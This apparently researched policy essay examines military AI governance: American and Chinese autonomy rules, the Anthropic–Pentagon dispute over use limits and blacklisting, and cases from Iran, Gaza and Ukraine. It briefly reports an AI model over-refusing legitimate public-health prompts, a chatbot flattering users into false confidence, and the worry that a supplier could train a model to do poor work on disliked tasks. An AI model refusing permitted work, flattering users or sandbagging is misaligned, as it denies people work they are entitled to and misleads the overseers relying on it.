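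Some Chinese military writers have gone further and predicted a "singularity" on the battlefield, after which human minds could no longer keep up with the fighting. An American officer who read these articles might well conclude that the United States had to hurry, and a Chinese officer could reasonably conclude the same about China from Hegseth's memorandum.

Chinese diplomats put more emphasis on restraint. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. But it defined these weapons very narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, act without any human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone that hunted and killed people by itself would not meet this definition if it had an off switch. Few armies would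 want a weapon they could never stop, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

In 2022 China told the same forum that autonomous weapons were acceptable if they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than the American standard. A drone that continued its search after losing radio contact would fail the Chinese test, but it could pass the American one if its commander had set suitable limits before launch. However, the American directive binds Pentagon staff, while China's paper only stated a negotiating position. The paper doesn't show what Chinese officers must do before they deploy a drone.

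China's leaders also have their own reason to keep humans in charge. The army belongs to the Communist Party, which insists on absolute leadership over it. The party already worries about disloyal generals, so it is unlikely to want machines that might disobey it. This gives Beijing a strong interest in technical control but does little for normative control, because no independent court or elected legislature can check what the party orders the machines to do.

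In NSPM-11, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". China's official position is that humans must stay in control. Neither government has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as records of how its officers use these systems.

### How far the rules reveal practice

Even in the United States, published rules don't fully show what the armed forces do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon.

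On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on whether the Pentagon's AI projects follow the six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021. According to NPR, the GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 projects, including systems that identify targets. Most of the 10 projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

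Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The survey also can't show whether the gaps existed before Hegseth's strategy. The staffing shortage is more worrying. The Pentagon's responsible AI division was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Three people can't closely supervise 300 projects, whatever principles apply. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but hadn't done so by 22 October.

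China has no body that publishes similar audits of its armed forces. Foreign researchers rely on procurement notices, patents and military journals, which show what the army wants to buy and what its officers are debating. The lack of published Chinese failures is therefore no evidence that Chinese safeguards work better.

### Which safeguards remain

The American changes have weakened outside limits on military AI more than they have weakened technical requirements:

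| Safeguard | Present position | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's bans and minimum practices | Removed, though a new policy may restore some | Depends on the new policy |
| Suppliers' limits on lawful uses | Removed wherever an "any lawful use" clause applies | Courts and Congress, but only for limits in law |
| Suppliers' power to disable a system in use | Removed under NSPM-11 | Commanders can still stop it |
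| Human judgement and senior review of autonomous weapons | Kept in the 2023 directive, with a revision due | The Pentagon, which must tell Congress about waivers |
| Testing for national security | Moved further into the security agencies | The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House |
| Responsibility for misuse | Kept within the chain of command | Superior officers, agency heads and the president |

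The advantage of keeping responsibility within the chain of command is that if a drone kills the wrong people, an identifiable officer has to answer for it and can't simply blame the software. But the chain of command is a poor check on the people at the top of it. Eisenhower's secret permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons, for example, passed through an intact chain of command. Congress can obtain information that officers would rather withhold, so its reporting requirements are among the most valuable safeguards left.

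These rules would be much less useful for a superintelligence, because they depend on operators being able to see when a system is going wrong and correct it.

Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a committee of senior officials to write a policy for AI that approaches or reaches AGI, with safeguards to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon was supposed to establish it by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

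## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

The Pentagon could rewrite most of its AI rules on its own, but the "any lawful use" clause needed its suppliers' agreement, and one supplier, Anthropic, refused. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. The dispute led to two court cases and an unusually full public record of an argument about who may limit a state's use of AI.

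### From negotiation to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

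The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March.

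Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

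The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the armed forces from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped any military supplier, even one that sold boots, from using Claude for routine tasks such as writing invoices.

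Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation came afterwards, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products to be removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and also applied the ban to defence companies' contracts.

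The Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. The speed of that deal shows how little one company's refusal can achieve when its competitors are willing to sell. In a leaked memorandum to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

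### The case for government authority

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams.

This is a serious argument, and people who distrust Hegseth can still accept it. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He may have been right to fear escalation, but he made the decision without having been elected. A supplier with a large business in China might object just as firmly to helping defend Taiwan.

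Michael also complained that an officer facing a swarm of incoming drones can't wait for someone at Anthropic to answer the phone. He said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

In his memorandum Michael went further, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic can't do this, because it delivers a finished model and can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down once it is running on military systems. In this respect Claude on a Pentagon network differs from Starlink, a live service that its owner can withhold.

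The government offered no evidence to the contrary and shifted to a different worry, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model and that AI is too opaque for testing to find it. This worry is partly reasonable, since a company could in principle train a model to do poor work on tasks it disliked. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. The argument also supports Anthropic's position, because if the Pentagon can't establish by testing how a model will behave, it has less reason to let that model choose whom to kill.

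The government's remaining argument was about trust. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, defends this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but he thinks a vendor creates too much uncertainty for commanders when it keeps control over lawful uses of something they depend on.

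### Anthropic's case for the two limits

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended each limit differently. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but today's models aren't reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and said it had not accepted.

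A manufacturer can warn an air force not to fly its helicopter in icy conditions without claiming authority over the war, and Anthropic has seen its models fail in ways that its customers haven't. However, a weapon's reliability depends on its sensors, its targets and the orders its operators receive, and the Pentagon knows far more about those. If military tests showed that a model was reliable enough for some narrow task, such as shooting down drones over open sea, Anthropic's contract would still have forbidden that use until Anthropic agreed. The argument from reliability therefore justifies a warning and a right to turn down the work more easily than a lasting veto.

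Amodei argued that the law on surveillance is out of date. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports Parnell's reply that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out very little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But the two men probably meant different things by surveillance. Suppose an agency buys the location records of two million phones and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest, with their home addresses. Nobody has tapped a phone or searched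 a house, so the agency's lawyers might well call this lawful, in which case the Pentagon's clause would allow a use that Anthropic's limit would prohibit.

The Pentagon offered new wording before the deadline, but Anthropic said the wording had "made virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune (2026). A government can reasonably refuse to sign a promise it intends to keep, since the next supplier may ask for one it does not intend to keep. That would explain why the Pentagon walked away from the contract, but not why it tried to stop others from dealing with Anthropic.

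### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, one from 2011 and one from 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her remark that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism of the government and had given the company no chance to respond. She relied heavily on Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had increased when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the 2011 law was aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

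The officials' conduct supports her view that they did not really fear sabotage. Within weeks of the designation, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing, reports that government lawyers told Lin the designation under the 2011 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a Pentagon national security system. If Claude were a tool for sabotage, the code it wrote would be an obvious way to carry it out.

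The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was much more deferential. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in continuing to use Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that, in Katsas's opinion, balancing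 the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and argues that Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

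The two rulings left Anthropic partly blacklisted:

| Measure | Position after the September ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked by the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked; the government admits it had no basis in statute |
| Designation under the 2011 law | Struck down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | In force, with the request for a rehearing pending |
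| The Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude | Never in dispute |

The administration is not entirely united. In early September, Michael publicly insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company's status (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

The judges disagreed about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to let the armed forces use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Neither court decided whether the armed forces should use AI for those purposes.

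### Should Congress or the courts draw the line?

Many people would rather leave these limits to Congress than to Hegseth or Amodei. Members of Congress are elected and can question officials under oath. A statute would also bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself, so officials couldn't avoid the limits by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI. Amodei's argument that surveillance law is outdated is another reason for Congress to act, since it could update the law.

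Congress has had enough time to act on the surveillance problem. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never passed it. In this dispute, Congress was also slow to use the powers it already had. The 2011 law required Hegseth to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic. He sent them six identical letters that discussed no such measures, and Congress did not ask for more information.

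Courts can enforce limits on the government only when someone with a right to sue finds out that it has broken them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was monitoring them. Someone would have the same difficulty if a classified AI system had pieced together their movements.

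This weakens the Pentagon's argument that "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to the law. In a secret programme, the executive's lawyers decide what is lawful, at least at first. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. Government lawyers approved the programme, and the public did not learn of it until December 2005. If an AI supplier bound by an "all lawful uses" clause had been involved in those four years, and its lawyers had thought the programme illegal, it would have had no contractual ground for objecting unless it was prepared to challenge the government over the programme's legality.

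Congress is still the best body to set the limits, but it has not yet done so for either of the disputed uses. Until it does, removing a supplier's limits mostly transfers the decision to the executive branch.

### Was rivalry with China the cause?

Hegseth's January strategy made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory and justified haste by describing military AI as a race. But the race does not seem to have been his only reason for disliking limits on use. The Pentagon had already demanded these terms from Anthropic the previous autumn, and Hegseth put the clause under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

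Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the blacklist. Trump attacked a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth complained about arrogance and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement he associated with Anthropic. Amodei, by contrast, opened his statement with the need to defeat "autocratic adversaries" and said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

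Banning Claude also worked against winning the AI race, because it deprived the armed forces of a model that Hegseth admired and forced them to spend months replacing it. He may have expected the threat to work, in which case he was risking a short delay to gain unrestricted access. But once the threat had failed, a government that cared mainly about speed could have kept Claude for everything except the two disputed uses. Amodei says that excluding those uses had not slowed Claude's adoption up to that point.

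A war probably mattered more in this dispute than the AI race did. Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of its technology during active military operations, though Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit also gave the war as a reason for leaving the designation in place. Rivalry with China helped justify the clause, but there is little sign that it caused the blacklisting. The case is therefore weak evidence that a race makes governments remove suppliers' limits, though it is much better evidence of how a government may treat a supplier that resists.

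### Do a company's limits count as normative control?

Anthropic's limits were weaker than either side's language suggested. Setting limits is only one part of normative control, and the company couldn't check whether the armed forces followed them and had little means of enforcing them. The military version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If an officer had used Claude to track protesters, the company would have found out only through a leak, and could then have done little except go to court or withhold its next model.

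A company can build stronger limits into the model by training it to refuse. Refusals work even when nobody outside is watching, but they can be crude. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. Relying on a company's ethics to restrain the Pentagon in this way means accepting that refusals may also obstruct scientists studying an outbreak.

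The public has no vote on these limits. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during private negotiations, and it could drop the last two whenever its managers or investors wanted. It is under considerable financial pressure to do so. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Even so, Anthropic's refusal did more for public accountability than its contract had. Before the refusal, hardly anyone outside the Pentagon and the company knew what the contract ruled out. Afterwards, former judges, retired officers and civil liberties groups argued about those limits in court, and the government had to publish its reasons. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to object in public without being punished for it, but gives the company no say in how the Pentagon uses AI.

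A poorer company might not risk objecting. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Suppliers that give in quietly leave no court record, so one famous refusal can't show how common refusals are. The case also comes from a single country under an unusually combative administration. China's government has much more power over its companies, and a Chinese supplier that wanted such limits would be unlikely to reach court.

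The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic because OpenAI and others sold similar models. If one company had superintelligence and its rivals were far behind, the government would have no substitute and would be more tempted to threaten the company with the Defense Production Act. The company's power would then depend largely on where the system ran. The company could not switch off a system running on the government's own computers, just as Anthropic cannot switch off Claude there today. But if the system ran on the company's computers, its executives could withdraw it from the army in the middle of a war, and Michael's fear would be justified. Either way, Congress would need its own inspectors with access to those computers to find out what the system was doing.

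## How AI has been used in war and intelligence

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces used Claude in a major air attack on Iran within hours of President Trump's order to stop using it. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed its use, though the Pentagon had not said exactly what the model was doing. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that Claude and similar tools searched intercepted communications and satellite data, then flagged possible targets to commanders. An internal Pentagon memo described in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* suggested further uses in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

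Commanders formally made the decisions, but it is much harder to establish whether they could have noticed a mistake. Armed forces seldom publish their errors, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, or from governments and manufacturers that have an interest in defending their conduct or selling their products.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN how an AI mistake nearly sent armed Americans onto a Chinese ship. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report told the US military that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account step by step:

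1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with intercepted communications from classified databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
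4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation went no further.

The analyst had the best chance of catching the error, having both the manifest and the chatbot's answer. But a manifest can be hard to interpret. Vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, for example, are used in both uranium centrifuges and ordinary factories, so someone who isn't a nuclear specialist might find a chatbot's explanation convincing. A chatbot can also strengthen a suspicion its user already has. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' flattering manner gives people false confidence and maintains their existing biases. Nobody has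 reported whether the analyst suspected the ship before asking the chatbot.

The second use of AI made the error harder for others to see. Readers could once treat polish in an intelligence report as a rough sign of care, because it showed that a trained person had spent at least some time on it. Officials had to investigate to learn that AI was involved, which suggests that the report did not say so prominently. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that commanders treated the report as accurate.

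They may also have thought it was well supported. A report that draws on public information and intercepts looks as if two independent sources agree, but here one chatbot had drawn the conclusion from both, so a single mistake was enough to make it wrong. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional remedy of checking information against several sources. That would have helped only if somebody had gone back to the original documents without using the same chatbot.

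People who were about to act on the report caught the error by asking where the information came from. What prompted them to ask is unknown. If the rules require such a review before every boarding, a safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the United States was lucky. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the problem. This appears to be a misreading, because CNN's text, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), credits officials who "dug deeper". No one has reported how much time those officials had, only that planes were already in the air.

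CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Two described the preparations to board, and one of them and a third source described the aircraft. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The outline is credible, but outsiders can't judge how foolish the mistake was. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

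Human analysts have made a very similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

Chatbots make accusations of this kind much easier to produce. Suppose analysts use a chatbot to check the manifests of 10,000 ships, only one of which carries nuclear parts, and it raises a false alarm on one harmless ship in every thousand. They would get about ten false alarms and at most one true one. A commander who received one of these warnings should think it roughly ten times more likely to be false than true, even though the chatbot is right about 99.9 percent of harmless ships.

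Fortune (2024) had already reported a warning from the CIA's technology chief that such models make things up. Analysts had their own chatbot, Osiris, by then. Hegseth's January strategy nevertheless promised the leading models to three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level. The Jerusalem Post reports complaints from officials that parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. According to the Maritime Executive, similar errors had happened before, and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI office was also short of staff.

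Rivalry with China helped create these conditions. Officials told CNN that the United States must keep up in military AI in case it has to fight China or another adversary. A tool the Pentagon adopted partly for that reason could therefore have caused an accidental clash with China. But there is no sign that fear of Chinese AI made this analyst skip a check, and the war with Iran was a more immediate reason to hurry.

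### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American targeting system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. The current version, from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, intercepts and other data on one screen. It recommends targets, and a human decides whether to strike them.

Maven saves a great deal of labour. In a case study cited by the Associated Press, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that AI helped the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit in recent history, with 2,000 fewer people. But that also leaves fewer people who might notice that a target looks wrong. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent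 in snow. Those figures are old, and the system has probably improved since.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, using hundreds of coordinates from the software, according to Military Times, which cites the Washington Post. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to check each one, because many teams work at once and planners choose fixed targets such as air bases long before a war. The Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent checking them.

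One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150 deaths. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, which only summarises other outlets' stories, gives 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Sources who knew the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the building. If both accounts are right, somebody had the correct information, but it never reached the people who approved the strike.

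Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that his forces used AI tools to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. His statement does not address whether a human verified the target, which is the question raised in the inquiries. Military Times found that the people asking were still waiting for an official explanation.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame human error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

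The sources who blame humans for the school strike have a precedent. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had put the intended target in the wrong place and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. AI was not involved. But out-of-date records do more harm when software can turn them into hundreds of coordinates while the number of people checking them stays the same. Nobody has shown that AI selected the school, and the sources may be right that humans were to blame, but it doesn't follow that the software's speed was harmless.

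### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's armed forces have used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year there, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021.

The most serious allegations concern a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published the accounts of six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on clues such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved the lists for general use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90 percent accurate.

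An officer still had to approve each target. One of the six said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 people who were not militants. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers, and men who shared a militant's name or had his old phone, and checking a target's sex would miss nearly all of these errors.

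The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

These accounts conflict about what the system did, but both can be accurate about human review. A rule can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The six officers are anonymous, and outsiders can't test their figures. But they were describing their own work, and their account is specific enough that the military could refute it with records of how long analysts spent on each name, though it has not published any.

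Much of the harm the officers described came from human decisions, and even perfect software would not have prevented it. They said commanders allowed strikes on junior militants to kill 15 or 20 civilians each, and preferred to bomb these men at home because they were easier to find there. The officers also described constant demands for more targets, but these came from a war that had already begun, not from an Israeli effort to beat another country's AI.

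### The last seconds of a drone attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, radio jamming has led armies to automate part of their drone attacks. A pilot normally steers a small explosive drone by watching its camera feed, and loses control when the enemy jams the signal or the drone drops behind a hill. With last-stage guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen and locks on, and software steers the drone the rest of the way.

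Kateryna Bondar, writing for CSIS in 2025, estimated that such autonomy raises the success rate of drone strikes from between 10 and 20 percent to about 70 or 80 percent. If so, an army needs one or two drones to hit a target that used to take eight or nine. These estimates depend heavily on reports from soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to promote the technology. There are no comparable public figures for strikes on the wrong target.

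The pilot checks the target before locking on. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the signal has gone and a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, the pilot can't call off the attack. The software might also lose a truck in smoke and follow a different one. Still, this kind of autonomy gives up little human judgement compared with artillery, because a gunner can't recall a shell either and never sees the target from close up.

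Letting a drone search for its own targets would give up much more human control. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia had such a drone, the V2U, which would count as an autonomous weapon if the claim is right. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and is based on an examination of wreckage, so it is better evidence of what the drone may be able to do than of how Russian troops use it.

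The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of rivalry removing humans from a decision. When one side improves its jamming, the other benefits from making its drones less dependent on a pilot, and neither can return to manual control without many of its attacks failing.

### What is known about China

China has not fought a major war since 1979, and no public source documents a case in which its armed forces used a language model in an operation. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), written for the security company Recorded Future, gathers indirect evidence of their clear interest from military newspapers, research papers, patent applications and purchasing records. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and civilian universities described adapting Llama, an American model that anyone can download, to analyse public information for military intelligence. That December, a state-owned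 defence institute applied for a patent on a military model that would learn from intercepts, satellite images and reports by human spies. A Chinese contractor says it has supplied the army with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek's.

A patent application doesn't show that anybody uses the invention, and a contractor has a reason to exaggerate. Haver did not test the technical claims and concludes that the extent of use remains unclear. The sources contain even less information about how long Chinese officers spend checking a model's answers, or how often the answers are wrong.

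Chinese military researchers recognise the danger. The June 2024 paper warned that current models hallucinate too seriously for direct use in this kind of intelligence work. A February 2024 paper warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Haver adds that a model built to conform to Communist Party ideology may make intelligence less objective, a problem American analysts are less likely to face.

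The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that MizarVision, a private Chinese company, boasts that it located American weapons in the Middle East before the Iran war and exposed how aircraft carrier groups refuel. The company doesn't list its clients or disclose where its data comes from, so its claims are weak evidence of what the Chinese army can do.

The United States has a longer record of known failures than China, partly because American officials talk to reporters. If a Chinese analyst made the same mistake about an American ship, the public would probably never hear of it.

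### Could AI make attacks more precise?

Supporters of military AI argue that it can spare civilians and help armed forces obey the law. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and software can make more checks feasible. For example, a program that compared every proposed target with recent satellite images and public maps might have spotted the school in Minab.

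AI can make each strike more precise and still leave civilians worse off if an army uses the time it saves to attack more targets. Suppose AI cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 4 percent to 1 percent, but also lets the army attack 1,000 targets instead of 100. The number of mistaken strikes would rise from four to ten. If the army kept to 100 targets, the number would fall to one.

Admiral Bradley, whose command employed the analyst in the ship episode, said in a speech that AI makes possible missions that special forces could not have attempted years ago, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He gave the example of the April rescue of an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines. But he also warned that AI-made fakes are eroding confidence in digital information, and that hostile AI agents could alter the data his forces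 rely on. At the Tampa conference in May, he had imagined AI choosing targets one day, but not until people could be confident that it would direct violence only where they intended.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to lower the classification of top-secret intelligence within seconds so that drone operators could see it. Operators who know more about a target should make fewer mistakes. But lowering a classification usually means removing details about sources, and if a bot also removed a warning that the source was unreliable, the operator would have no reason to hesitate.

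### Haste, technology or policy?

Most of these failures had more than one cause, and the evidence for each cause varies:

| Case | Haste | Technology | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Likely in wartime, but the analyst's deadline is unknown | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Wide access to chatbots with no joint rules for catching errors |
| School in Minab | Plausible, with over 1,000 targets in a day | No proof that AI chose the school | Outdated records and neglect of targeting as a career |
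| Gaza | Commanders demanded more targets, by the officers' account | About one name in ten was wrong, by the same account | Brief checks and high permitted civilian deaths |
| Ukraine | Jamming rewards whoever automates first | Software may follow the wrong object | Armies accept attacks that a pilot may be unable to stop |

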